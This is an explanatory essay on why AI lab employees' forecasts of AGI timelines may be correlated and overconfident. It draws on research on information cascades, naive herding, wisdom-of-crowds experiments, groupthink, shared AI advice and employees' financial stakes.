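The right answer may also change, and just the possibility that it has can break a cascade. In the lab example, people would start using their own signals again if they thought there was more than a one-in-nine chance that the answer had flipped.

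When people conform because they fear punishment or like to fit in, their conformity is harder to reverse than an informational cascade, and it gets harder to reverse as the crowd grows.

A public signal that arrives before anyone has given a forecast can start a cascade instead of ending one. If the whole staff first sees a demonstration that is slightly more reliable than each person's own signal, all of them will follow it and none of their private evidence will show in their forecasts.

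### Yes-or-no answers and exact probabilities

Cascades depend on people's choices being coarse, a condition that descriptions of them often leave out. Suppose each employee instead states an exact probability and colleagues interpret it correctly. The first employee has a signal for yes and says 67%. The second also has a signal for yes and says 80%. The third has a signal for no and says 67%. She still thinks yes is more likely, but everyone can infer her signal from the drop from 80% to 67%.

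Each statement now adds one signal to the shared evidence. After a hundred employees have spoken, about two thirds of them with correct signals, the odds in favour of the truth will typically be billions to one. An outsider could read only the last statement, because it reflects all 100 signals.

*Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) credits the economist In Ho Lee with showing in 1993 that rational people who can choose from a fine enough range of actions almost surely reach the truth eventually. The figures below come from applying the lab example's assumptions to different kinds of answer.

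| What each employee states | Odds when a cascade starts | Chance that the cascade is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, with a coin toss for ties | 2.5 to 1 | 29% |
| Yes, no or "exactly even" | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| A probability to the nearest 10% | 64 to 1 | 1.5% |
| An exact probability | No cascade | – |

Giving people more options doesn't always prevent a cascade. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* gives an example in which people choose among 0, 1/2 and 1, and each picks the number closest to his or her probability. Someone whose only evidence is a signal that is right 70% of the time has a probability of 70% or 30%, and picks 1/2 either way. If lab employees used "maybe" like this, the first would say "maybe" whatever her signal was, and everyone after her would do the same because they would learn nothing from the earlier answers.

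Whether people herd also depends on how they are rewarded. In the formal version of Banerjee's model, people can choose any point on a line, but they still herd because they gain only by choosing exactly the correct point. An office bet that paid only those who named the exact year would encourage the same kind of copying.

"AGI is close" is a coarse statement, because an employee might say it whether they put the chance of AGI within three years at 55% or 95%. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Signing a public statement is coarser still, since a person either signs or doesn't.

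### Followers who count the same evidence many times

To correctly interpret a colleague's exact probability, such as 80%, an employee has to remember that it already reflects what that colleague heard from others. Eyster and Rabin studied naive followers, who forget this and treat each earlier opinion as if it came only from the speaker's private evidence.

Suppose the first two employees have signals for yes and the next four have signals for no. The third employee hears 67% and 80%, which are odds of 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If she is naive, she multiplies them to get 8 to 1, which counts the first employee's signal twice because the second employee's forecast already includes it. Her own signal halves the odds to 4 to 1, so she says 80%.

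| Employee | Private signal | Statement if everyone is rational | Statement if everyone is naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | Yes | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | No | 67% | 80% |
| 4 | No | 50% | 94% |
| 5 | No | 33% | 99.6% |
| 6 | No | 20% | 99.998% |

The naive employees become almost certain of yes even though most of the evidence points to no. The overcounting doubles with each new speaker, and the tenth employee counts the first signal 256 times.

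Eyster and Rabin simulated this with signals of widely varying strength, some of them almost conclusive. Naive followers became fully confident of the wrong answer about 11% of the time. When people were rational, the tenth speaker gave the right answer a probability of 5% or less only 0.2% of the time.

Rational people can only rarely be both confident and wrong. Someone who starts from even odds and updates correctly will be at least 99% sure of the wrong answer no more than about 1% of the time. In the yes-or-no cascade, 29% of groups settle on the wrong answer, but the followers know that the earlier answers justify only 71% confidence. If a lab's staff were nearly certain of a short timeline and turned out to be wrong, naive following would explain their error better than a rational cascade.

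More evidence doesn't necessarily correct the error. Eyster and Rabin also considered three people who take turns speaking forever, each receiving a new private signal before every turn. Any of them could learn the truth by ignoring the other two, but if they are naive, all three can still become certain of the wrong answer.

Naive followers don't overcount evidence that they know everyone shares. If the whole staff watched a demonstration together, each employee knows that colleagues' enthusiasm comes from it. In this model, overcounting occurs when opinions pass through a chain of private conversations, because nobody can tell how much of a colleague's confidence came from somebody else.

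Real people probably fall between the two columns of the table. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) call it unrealistic to expect people to fully account for the redundancy in their neighbours' choices when all the neighbours choose the same thing.

### One person whom everyone observes

In the basic model, all signals are equally good. Suppose instead that the first speaker is a leader whose signal is right 70% of the time, against 67% for everyone else. If the second employee's signal conflicts with the leader's, he no longer tosses a coin. He follows the leader, whose signal is better, and so does everyone after him. The group is then right 70% of the time, compared with 71% without a better-informed leader.

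If the first speaker's signal were right only 65% of the time, the second employee would trust his own signal more and always follow it. Later employees would learn from both answers, and the group would be right about 76% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that, in general, everyone from the third person on is better off if the first person is slightly less well informed than they are, rather than slightly better informed.

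If the leader had much better information and was right 95% of the time, a group that followed the leader would also be right 95% of the time. The followers' agreement would still add no information, so an outsider would only need to know how reliable the leader was.

Some institutions have changed the order of speaking for this reason. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* gives the example of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, whose judges, according to the Talmud, voted from least to most senior. Some modern courts, including those of the US Navy, have similar rules.

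A few people who ignore the crowd can also help end wrong cascades. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2018) models a group in which some people act only on their own signal and the others don't know who they are. Wrong cascades eventually break even if such people become steadily rarer, as long as this doesn't happen too quickly. They can still be a large share of a small group. When signals are right two times in three, the formula for the fastest long-run learning has roughly the first 35 people all ignoring the others, and about 230 of the first 10,000.

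### Copying to look competent

The people described so far want only to be right. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) found in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who care about their reputation in the job market may copy one another's investments and ignore substantial private information.

In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each manager is either smart and receives an informative signal, or dumb and receives pure noise, but neither knows which he is. Employers see both decisions and the outcome, then judge each manager's ability. Smart managers tend to receive the same signal, so if the decisions differ, employers suspect that at least one manager is dumb. The second manager can avoid this suspicion by copying the first, even if he expects the investment to lose money.

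Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the model, showed that copying doesn't require smart managers to receive similar signals. Once the first manager has invested, the investment looks more likely to succeed. The second manager wants the market to think he saw success coming, so he may invest despite a contrary signal.

Something similar could happen with timelines. Nobody can check a forecast for 2035 for years, and until then colleagues may judge a forecaster by whether she agrees with people they already consider competent. A junior researcher who shared an unusual forecast would then risk her reputation immediately and might wait a decade for any credit.

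People in an informational cascade believe what they say because earlier answers have persuaded them, whereas people who copy to protect their reputation may not. An anonymous poll removes the reputational motive but doesn't undo a cascade, so a large gap between employees' public and anonymous timelines would suggest that concern for reputation was affecting the public ones.

### How well a lab fits the model

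Bikhchandani and colleagues looked for examples where people act one after another, combine their own information with what others have done, see others' actions but don't hear their reasons, and face no penalty for choosing differently.

Lab employees form their views in something like a sequence. A new employee may hear the timelines of the chief executive and several colleagues before first using an internal model. The order need not be strict, as long as many people hear earlier views before they commit to their own. But unlike people in the cascade model, who choose only once, employees can change their minds later.

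The biggest difference between a lab and the model is that colleagues exchange reasons and data. If people in the model could see earlier signals as well as earlier choices, they would eventually settle on the right answer, because even someone who went along with the majority would add her evidence to what later people could see. An engineer who says "two years" and shows a colleague the test results behind that forecast passes on evidence as well as an opinion. This probably happens every day within a team working on the same project, and it makes a long cascade there unlikely.

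Employees share less evidence between teams, because companies limit who knows each secret. An employee may notice that everyone on a restricted project has become very confident but be unable to find out why. She then sees the choice but not the signal, as in the model. A cascade is therefore more likely to spread across a company than to start among the people closest to the evidence.

New models are the kind of public news that breaks cascades. In the worked example, one weak test result was enough to make a hundred unanimous answers fragile, and a new model is usually much stronger evidence than that. But the evidence is mostly about what AI will be able to do soon. A cascade about whether AI can complete a week-long software task would not last long after the staff had tried a new model on such tasks. A cascade about whether AI will transform the economy by 2035 could last through several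 releases, since each release provides little evidence about how quickly businesses will adopt AI or what might slow it down.

A cascade hides more information when more of the group's evidence is private. The model's signals are all independent, so a cascade hides nearly everything the group knows. If lab employees' evidence is mostly shared, a cascade hides much less. In the last section's example, though, most of what the employees knew between them was private evidence, which a cascade would hide.

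Naive following fits a lab better than the strict cascade does. It requires only that employees hear many colleagues' opinions and lose track of where those opinions came from, which is easy in a company where people talk about timelines over lunch. It can occur without yes-or-no answers and even when new evidence arrives regularly. Exchanging reasons also helps prevent it, because when two colleagues cite the same training run, others can see that both are relying on one piece of evidence.

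An outsider can use the same check by asking employees for a probability and the evidence behind it. If the tenth employee mentions a result that the first nine had not seen, her forecast is at least partly her own, though it may still share their errors.

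## What experiments show about groups that share opinions

In the cascade model, people compare earlier choices with their own evidence and follow whichever is stronger. Laboratory experiments can test whether real people do this, because experimenters know what each participant has seen.

### Cascades in the laboratory

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) had students take turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters were using, and students earned money for guessing correctly. One urn held two light balls and one dark, and the other held two dark and one light. Each student privately saw one ball from the urn and heard the earlier guesses, but didn't know which balls the others had seen. A ball's colour pointed to the right urn two times in three, so it was as reliable as an employee's signal in the last section's example.

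If the first guesses agreed, later students usually followed them, even when their own ball was evidence for the other urn. These cascades formed in a little over 70% of the rounds in which the early guesses made it rational to follow.

People seem to follow others less readily than they should. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined the data from 13 experiments of this kind. When following others was the better choice, participants did so only 44% of the time. On average, they abandoned their own signal only if the odds that it was wrong were more than 2 to 1, whereas a rational person would abandon it at anything above even odds.

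Part of this result came from the method. Weizsäcker estimated the reliability of the signals from the data, while the participants knew the true reliability from their instructions. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, simulated players who understood the evidence correctly but sometimes chose wrongly by accident. In one simulation, these players followed others 88% of the time when they should have, but Weizsäcker's method estimated 61%.

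Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then repeated the analysis with the true reliabilities, on 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants. People followed others 60% of the time when they should have, and followed their own signal 92% of the time when that was better. They switched to following others when the odds that their own signal was wrong reached about 1.6 to 1. Their mistakes cost them fairly little, as they earned 87% of what the best choices would have paid when they should have followed others, and 93% when they should have trusted themselves. In a separate experiment with almost 20,000 observations, the same three researchers found almost no bias towards one's own signal.

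A mild bias of this kind slightly hurts the person who has it but helps everyone who comes later. In the last section's lab, where employees toss a coin if the evidence is balanced, 29% of groups settle on the wrong answer. Suppose instead that employees abandon their own signal only when the odds against it, counting that signal, are at least 1.6 to 1, and that their colleagues know this. An employee with balanced evidence then states her own signal. A cascade starts only when one answer is two ahead, which puts the odds at 4 to 1, so 20% of cascades are wrong. If employees required odds of more than 2 to 1, one answer would have to be three ahead, and only 11% of cascades would be wrong.

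So a cascade at a real lab might hide slightly less private evidence than the theory predicts, but the corrected figures don't justify assuming a much larger difference. Expertise doesn't always prevent cascades. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite experiments at the Chicago Board of Trade in which financial professionals followed other people's wrong choices instead of their own signals.

### Seeing other people's estimates

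Forecasting a year is more like estimating a quantity than choosing an urn. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had registered in 2006. The students were divided into groups of 12, but each sat alone in a cubicle, answered every question five times and earned money for coming close. Between answers, they saw their group's average for two of the questions, every member's answer for two others, and no information about the group's answers for the remaining two.

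When students saw other people's answers, their estimates converged, but the group's overall estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The students nevertheless grew more confident. (Lorenz and colleagues judged accuracy by the geometric mean, because a few enormous guesses ruined the ordinary average. Switzerland has 184 inhabitants per square kilometre. The geometric mean of the first guesses was 132, and the ordinary average was 2,644.)

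The convergence is a bigger problem for an outsider who wants to know how uncertain a group's answer is. Lorenz and colleagues counted how many of the 12 estimates were above the truth and how many were below, and used the smaller number as a score. A score of 6 means that the truth is in the middle of the group's estimates, and 0 means that it is outside their range. Seeing other people's answers lowered the score by about one point. Someone who treats the range of timelines at a lab as the range of plausible dates could therefore exclude the true date, and couldn't detect the mistake from how confident the employees are.

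The students themselves probably benefited. If the spread of a group's estimates shrinks while the error of its average stays the same, the individual estimates must have become more accurate on average. An employee who listens to colleagues can likewise improve her own forecast without improving the lab's average.

Other researchers doubted the Zurich result that sharing estimates does not improve the average. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) calls it surprising, because an earlier study had found that giving people statistics or arguments as feedback made their estimates more accurate.

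Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran a much larger experiment, with 1,360 people recruited online. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a pictured meal or the number of candies in a jar. Those in groups of 40 then saw the average answer of the people they were connected to, and could revise their own answer twice. In the decentralised groups, everyone was connected to four others. In the centralised groups, one person was connected to all the others, who were connected only to that person. A control group revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

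The spread of estimates in the decentralised groups fell by 43%, much as it had in Zurich, but this time the group's answer also improved. The error of the average fell by 10%, the error of the median by 12%, and the typical individual's error by 23%. Becker (2018), whose doctoral thesis includes the experiment, argues that the Zurich study was too small to detect an improvement of this size.

The average improved because the people whose first answers were furthest off tended to change them most. Suppose that transformative AI will arrive in 2031, and that one employee says 2030 and another says 2040. Their average, 2035, is four years late. After they compare forecasts, the more accurate employee moves a tenth of the way towards her colleague, and he moves halfway towards her. They now say 2031 and 2035, so their average is only two years late. If she had moved halfway and he had moved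 a tenth of the way, they would have ended up at 2035 and 2039, and their average would have been six years late.

Sharing forecasts therefore helps the average when the people who hold firm are the more accurate ones. Someone who has counted the candies carefully knows they have a good reason to hold firm. Nobody has had much feedback on long timelines, so employees who hold firm may just be more senior or stubborn.

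It may also matter whether people share numbers or yes-or-no answers. Becker notes that on yes-or-no questions, confident people seem to be more accurate only if the majority is right. If the majority is wrong, sharing opinions could make it larger. Becker knew of no experiment that had tested this for simple exchanges of opinion, but the possibility is one more reason to prefer a stated year to "AGI is close".

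### When one person is at the centre

In the centralised groups, everyone else's answers moved towards the central person's. This improved the group's average if that person's first answer lay in the direction of the truth and worsened it otherwise. Overall, these groups were as likely to become less accurate as more accurate.

Becker and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which each person moves to a weighted average of their own answer and the answers they see. In a hypothetical lab of 40 people who weight the two equally, the chief executive forecasts 2028 and the other 39 employees forecast 2036 on average. The employees see only the chief executive's forecast, and the chief executive sees their average. After one round, the employees' average and the chief executive's forecast are both 2032.

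One opinion now has as much influence on the result as the other 39 together. If all 40 forecasts were originally independent and equally accurate, the average after this one conversation is only as accurate as the average of 3.9 independent forecasts. In a decentralised group that followed the same rule, every original forecast would keep the same weight, so the average would still be as accurate as the average of 40 independent forecasts.

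No real company is this centralised, since employees also talk to each other. Still, a forecast that the chief executive gives at a company meeting reaches everyone at once, unlike a junior engineer's. An outsider should therefore give more weight to forecasts that employees wrote down before they heard the chief executive's.

*Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) calls centralisation the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyses four datasets with 2,885 participants and concludes that the result depends on both the shape of the network and how people's first estimates are distributed.

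The median is usually a safer summary of timeline forecasts than the ordinary average. In the Zurich question about population density, if all the students had converged on their ordinary average, their answer would have been 14 times too high. If they had all copied one typical student, they would have said about 130, which is much closer to the correct answer of 184. Timelines can be lopsided in a similar way. If an event is ten years off, a forecast can't be more than ten years too early, but it can easily be a century too late, so a few employees who say 2150 would raise the average a lot.

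### What groups leave out of discussion

Participants in Zurich and in the online groups saw only numbers, whereas coworkers can also explain their reasons. There is some evidence that this helps. Becker describes a 1973 experiment by Gustafson and colleagues in which talking made a group's estimates more accurate but written feedback did not. In a 2018 study by Navajas and colleagues, small groups that deliberated were more accurate than large groups of people who answered independently, and the arguments people exchanged seem to have been an important reason.

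But discussion can combine private evidence only if people mention it. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. One candidate clearly had more good qualities than the others. When every student read all the information, 83% of the groups chose that candidate.

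In another condition, each group had the same information in total, but the researchers divided the best candidate's good qualities among the four students, so each student saw only some of them and most preferred a weaker candidate. The groups could have identified the best candidate by pooling what they knew, but only 24% did, about the same as the share of students who had favoured that candidate before the discussion.

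Psychologists call this arrangement a *hidden profile*. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012), a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod of 65 such studies with 3,189 groups, found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. Groups talked much more about information every member had than about what only one member knew. Groups that brought up more of their members' private information made better decisions.

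Arithmetic explains some of this. Suppose each person in a meeting of ten has a 30% chance of mentioning a given fact they know. A fact that only one person knows comes up 30% of the time. A fact that all ten know comes up 97% of the time, because any of them can mention it.

When a lab's employees discuss timelines, they are almost certain to mention an impressive demonstration that everyone watched, but they may not mention a failed training run that only one engineer studied. In the earlier example with standard errors of 5 and 10 years, pooling all the evidence would have cut the typical error from 4.0 years to about 1.0. Hidden-profile experiments suggest that an ordinary discussion would achieve only part of that improvement, even if everyone were willing to share what they knew.

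### Counting the same evidence more than once

People also have trouble when the same evidence reaches them by several routes. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019), participants estimated an unknown number with the help of four computers, each of which produced an independent and unbiased signal. Some participants saw the four signals directly. Others saw computer A's signal and three reports, each of which averaged A's signal with the signal from one of the other computers. The instructions explained how the reports worked, so participants could recover the original signals.

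Suppose the signals are years. Computer A's signal is 2030 and the other three are 2040, so the best estimate is their average, 2037.5. The three reports are all 2035. A participant who averages the four numbers on the screen (2030 and three times 2035) gets 2033.75, which gives computer A's signal a weight of 62.5% instead of the correct 25%.

Many participants made this mistake. Some corrected for the overlap almost completely and others hardly at all.

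Most of these participants could do the necessary arithmetic, but they did not think of the overlap when the problem was moderately complicated. They did better when Enke and Zimmermann simplified the problem or directed their attention to the original signals.

Readers of forecasts by lab employees have a harder task than these participants, because nobody publishes a diagram of who got what information from whom. The experiment suggests listing the separate demonstrations, test results and training runs that employees cite before counting the employees. If ten employees cite the same two results, their forecasts then look like two pieces of evidence with ten interpretations.

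### Colleagues who consult the same AI

A newer source of correlated errors is AI advice, since colleagues may all ask the same model. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three older models from different companies, on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.77 on average. By the formula for the effective number of forecasts, the three models' forecasts are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites lower correlations, typically 0.1 to 0.3, among the members of human crowds.

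Some of this correlation arises because Spiro defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is either 0 or 1. Two forecasters who both give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads will make identical errors by this definition, although neither has made a mistake.

But all three models also shared a bias, overestimating how often the answer would be yes by 7 to 14 percentage points. On technology questions the average overestimate was 25 points, though that figure is rough because there were only 24 of them. A bias in that direction would tend to make AI timelines too short.

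Spiro then looked for signs that people had picked up the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Spiro compared the Metaculus crowd's forecasts just before the launch with its forecasts from February 2023 onwards. The crowd had moved towards the models' answers, but mainly because it was moving towards the truth. After allowing for that, a gap of 10 percentage points between the models and the crowd was associated with an extra shift of only 0.2 points towards the models' answers, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

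This is weak evidence that people are immune. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so the forecasters had little reason to defer to the models. In February 2023, ChatGPT was about three months old, and the models in Spiro's study did not exist yet. Lab employees who work with AI agents all day are in a very different position.

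Spiro also found that the human crowd's biases on five topics before ChatGPT appeared had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' biases. Five topics are too few to prove much, but Spiro's explanation that the models learned these biases from what people had written is plausible. If it is right, when an employee checks a forecast with a model, the model may confirm an error because it has the same bias.

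Consulting the same adviser can make each employee more accurate but make the average of their forecasts less accurate. Suppose a hundred employees' forecasts typically miss by 10 years, with independent errors, and an AI model's forecast also typically misses by 10 years, independently of theirs. Each employee then gives the model's forecast a weight of 30%. A typical employee's error falls from 10 years to 7.6, so each has a reason to consult the model. But all hundred forecasts now include 30% of the model's error, and the typical error of their average rises from 1 year to 3.1. The effective number of forecasts falls from 100 to about 6.

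The average, at 3.1 years, is still much better than one employee's forecast. Davis-Stober and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalyzed an experiment on sports betting. The experiment's researchers had manipulated the betting information to make people more biased, but the crowd still predicted better than its individual members in every condition.

Employees of one lab probably use their own company's models most, so they would miss even the small variety that three companies' models offer. But they may ask in different ways and receive different answers, which would reduce the correlation between their forecasts. No experiment has measured how much AI advice makes colleagues' timelines more alike.

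### From short tasks to years at one company

The online experiment by Becker and colleagues took twelve minutes, and participants had one minute for each answer. People who have worked together for years differ from those participants in ways that could make their shared forecasts better or worse.

Colleagues can learn whose judgement to trust. They can ask for reasons, return to a question a week later and run a test to settle a disagreement. An engineer who forgets to mention a failed training run on Monday may mention it on Thursday, whereas students choosing a candidate in an experiment get only one discussion. This should make colleagues better than strangers at combining evidence, at least on questions that soon have an answer, such as whether the next model will pass a certain test.

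On the other hand, most of these experiments left out pressure to agree. Lorenz and colleagues deliberately excluded leaders and persuasion, and paid people only for being right. Becker describes a 1955 experiment by Deutsch and Gerard in which people conformed less when they exchanged opinions anonymously than when they could see each other. Colleagues at a lab know each other's names, and some decide whether others are promoted. If estimates converge even among anonymous strangers in cubicles, they probably converge at least as much at a company.

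The tasks also differ from forecasting AI timelines. A jar holds a definite number of candies, and people's errors in estimating it are mostly independent. Forecasts of AI timelines can all be wrong for the same reason, such as an unexpected technical obstacle, and even good communication would not reveal it. A second experiment in Becker's thesis used financial forecasts, which are closer to this problem, but their outcomes are known far sooner than those of most AI timeline forecasts.

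For these reasons, the exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to a lab. A lab could measure part of the effect by asking its staff privately for their timelines before and after a company meeting on the subject. If the spread shrank and the average moved towards the chief executive's date, an outsider would do better to use the earlier answers.

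## Groupthink, leaders and money

Most of the experiments in the last section brought strangers together and paid them for correct answers. Lab employees also have bosses, friendships and shares in the company, and any of these can move colleagues towards the same forecast.

### Janis's theory of groupthink

In an early draft of his 1971 article *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis tried to explain how some of the ablest people in the American government had approved the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He used *groupthink* to mean a drive to agree that keeps a close group from weighing alternatives. He saw the same pattern in the navy's failure to prepare for an attack on Pearl Harbor, in the Korean War and in the escalation of the Vietnam War. According to *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), Janis compared these cases with two decisions he thought groups had made well,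 the Marshall Plan and the response to the Cuban missile crisis. He later added the Watergate cover-up, which he considered his best example of groupthink.

Janis's main precondition for groupthink was cohesion, meaning that members value the group and want to stay on good terms. Another article called *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) lists the others: little contact with outsiders, a leader who pushes a preferred option, no methodical way of making decisions, and members with similar backgrounds and beliefs. Stress also makes groupthink more likely, for example when the group faces a serious threat and sees little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's.

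Janis described eight symptoms:

- an illusion of invulnerability (when his intelligence chief lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers, the admiral at Pearl Harbor joked about it)
- explaining away warnings
- an unquestioned belief that the group is moral
- stereotypes of opponents as evil, weak or stupid
- pressure on dissenters (President Johnson greeted an adviser who had doubts about Vietnam as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing")
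- self-censorship (the historian Arthur Schlesinger objected to the Bay of Pigs plan in a memo but kept quiet in meetings)
- an illusion of unanimity, because members take silence for agreement
- "mindguards", who shield the leader from unwelcome information (Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger that the president had decided and that he should stop pushing)

In Janis's account, group members suppress their doubts without meaning to, because they have absorbed the group's norms. Groupthink therefore differs from reputational herding, in which people copy others to look competent, and an anonymous poll would not expose groupthink. But Esser describes a reanalysis by Clark McCauley, which found that in two of six groupthink decisions, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, members agreed in public but not in private.

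### Tests of the theory

Research has not confirmed the full theory, despite its popularity. Esser found only 11 laboratory studies from its first 25 years. Experimenters found little or no effect of cohesion, the factor Janis thought mattered most, and in one study members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more. Philip Tetlock and colleagues analysed ten historical decisions and found only a weak link between cohesion and the drive to agree.

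The results for leaders were more consistent. In an experiment by Matie Flowers, groups whose leader promoted an answer proposed fewer solutions and mentioned fewer facts than groups whose leader stayed neutral. Each member had some facts the others lacked, so a forceful leader seems to make it even harder for a group to pool private evidence. In an experiment by Carrie Leana, groups tended to accept a solution their leader stated early, although their members privately agreed with the group's choice less than members of other groups did.

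In 2000, Won-Woo Park ran a broader test, a role-playing experiment covering 23 of the theory's predictions. Aldag reports that two came out as predicted and seven came out significantly in the opposite direction. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about one of the 23 would look significant by chance, so two successes are hardly better than luck. Seven reversals are too many to attribute easily to chance. Rose reports in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (2011) that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables, so much of it remains untested rather than refuted.

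The historical cases are weaker evidence than they look, because researchers mostly chose decisions that had already ended badly. They would rarely study a group that agreed just as eagerly on a plan that worked. Aldag also points out that Janis meant the theory for extremely stressful decisions, which casual forecasts are not. Saying that a lab suffers from groupthink therefore explains very little. The finding about leaders is more useful, since the heads of AI labs often state their own forecasts in public.

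### Ignoring the same bad news

Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) gives a more precise account, using an economic model in which the members of an organisation all see the same news about a joint project. Nobody has private evidence, so members have nothing to learn from each other and an informational cascade cannot start. Each member either faces the news or puts it out of mind, then decides whether to keep working on the project. Hope is pleasant while it lasts, but it leads people to keep working on projects they should abandon.

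Denial of bad news spreads when people who deny it harm their colleagues. Suppose a lab stakes everything on automating AI research within two years, and a test then shows that this won't happen. If an employee's colleagues accept the result, the company changes course and survives. If they ignore it and keep spending, the company fails and its shares become worthless. The truth is much more unpleasant to think about in the second case, so the employee has a stronger reason to avoid it too.

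To put numbers on this, suppose employees start out with an 80% expectation of good news. If everyone works on the plan, each employee eventually gains 10 after good news or loses 10 after bad news. An employee's own work accounts for 20% of that result and colleagues' work for 80%. Working costs 1, and the pleasure or dread of waiting is worth a quarter of the gain or loss that the employee expects. If the news is bad, an employee's total payoff is:

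| | Colleagues face the news | Colleagues ignore the news |
|---|---|---|
| Employee faces the news | 0 | −10 |
| Employee ignores the news | −0.5 | −9.5 |

If colleagues ignore the news, an employee who faces it stops working but still loses 8 because of them, and dreading that loss takes away another 2, for a total of −10. An employee who ignores the news loses 1 by working and eventually loses the full 10, but feels hopeful until then. People who habitually ignore bad news can't fully trust their own optimism, so they expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and looking forward to that adds 1.5. The total is −9.5, slightly better than facing the news.

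If colleagues face the news and stop, an employee who ignores it loses 1 from the work and 2 from the damage it does. In a group where everyone normally faces bad news, an optimist fully trusts the optimism and expects 10, and the pleasure of looking forward to that is worth 2.5. This is less than the total loss of 3, so facing the news is better. With the same evidence, the same employee therefore does whatever the others do.

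In general, denial is contagious if carrying on after bad news does harm, so that the project's value *L* in that case is negative. A group can then settle into either realism or denial, for some range of how strongly people feel about the future, if

(1 − *q*)(*H* − *L*) < (1 − *a*)(−*L*)

where *q* is the chance of good news, *H* is the project's value after good news, and *a* is the share of an employee's payoff that comes from his or her own work. The right side is the harm that colleagues do by carrying on. In the example, it is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the left side is 0.2 × 20 = 4. If carrying on is still worthwhile after bad news, *L* is positive and denial limits itself, because colleagues' optimism makes the bad news less bad.

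Bénabou also shows that denial can spread from managers to workers. Workers may lose their jobs if managers risk the company on a mistake, while managers lose little if a worker is too hopeful. Managers' attitudes to bad news therefore affect workers' attitudes much more than the reverse.

Some evidence from other industries fits the model. Enron's employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, and most never sold, although they could have at almost any time. Bénabou also cites a finding that managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers or analysts of other industries to buy a house at the peak of the housing bubble. These managers worked close to the relevant data and risked their own money but still misjudged the market.

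Whether the model applies to an AI lab depends on how slower progress would affect the company. A lab that has committed to huge spending because it expects fast progress has a negative *L*. A lab that could do well on its existing products may not, and its employees' optimism would then not be contagious in this way. If employees did fall into denial, they would share a bias without copying anyone, and showing them all the same new evidence might not correct it.

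### Shares in the company

Many lab employees own shares whose price depends on what investors expect from AI. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in a deal that valued the company at $500 billion. Two years earlier, investors had been negotiating a similar purchase at $86 billion, so shares that employees kept until the later sale rose in price by a large multiple.

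Stakes like these can change beliefs. Bénabou describes an experiment by Guy Mayraz in which people predicted a future price after learning whether they would be buyers or sellers. They earned money for accuracy, but their predictions still varied with what they stood to gain from a high or low price.

Beliefs can also lead people to acquire shares. Jasmine Sun, who writes about Silicon Valley's AI community, has spoken off the record with researchers at frontier labs. She told 80,000 Hours that many young workers had tried to join a lab because they feared having no economic power in the future unless they owned part of frontier AI. A friend of hers in a Berkeley PhD programme said that about half her cohort had decided to graduate early to take jobs at AI labs. People like this expected powerful AI before they owned any shares. Shareholding and short timelines would therefore be correlated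 even if money had never changed anyone's mind.

In Bénabou's model, denial is more likely when people have few ways out, so an employee who has sold most of her shares has less reason to avoid bad news about the company. But the Enron example shows that people who can sell their shares don't always do so. Holding or selling is also not clear evidence of an employee's forecast, since she may keep shares for tax reasons or sell them to buy a house.

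### What employees are free to say

Confidentiality agreements let an employee give a forecast, such as "two years", but often not the reasons for it. Outsiders then can't tell whether two employees are relying on the same test result.

Non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, affect which conclusions become public. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns about risks. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, OpenAI had also asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement terms or risk losing shares they had already earned. After Vox reported on the terms in May 2024, OpenAI said it was removing some of the most onerous language, and it created a hotline for anonymous concerns.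 Since January 2026, a California law has also protected some employees of frontier labs who report catastrophic risks, though it does little for those who only want to explain their timeline forecasts.

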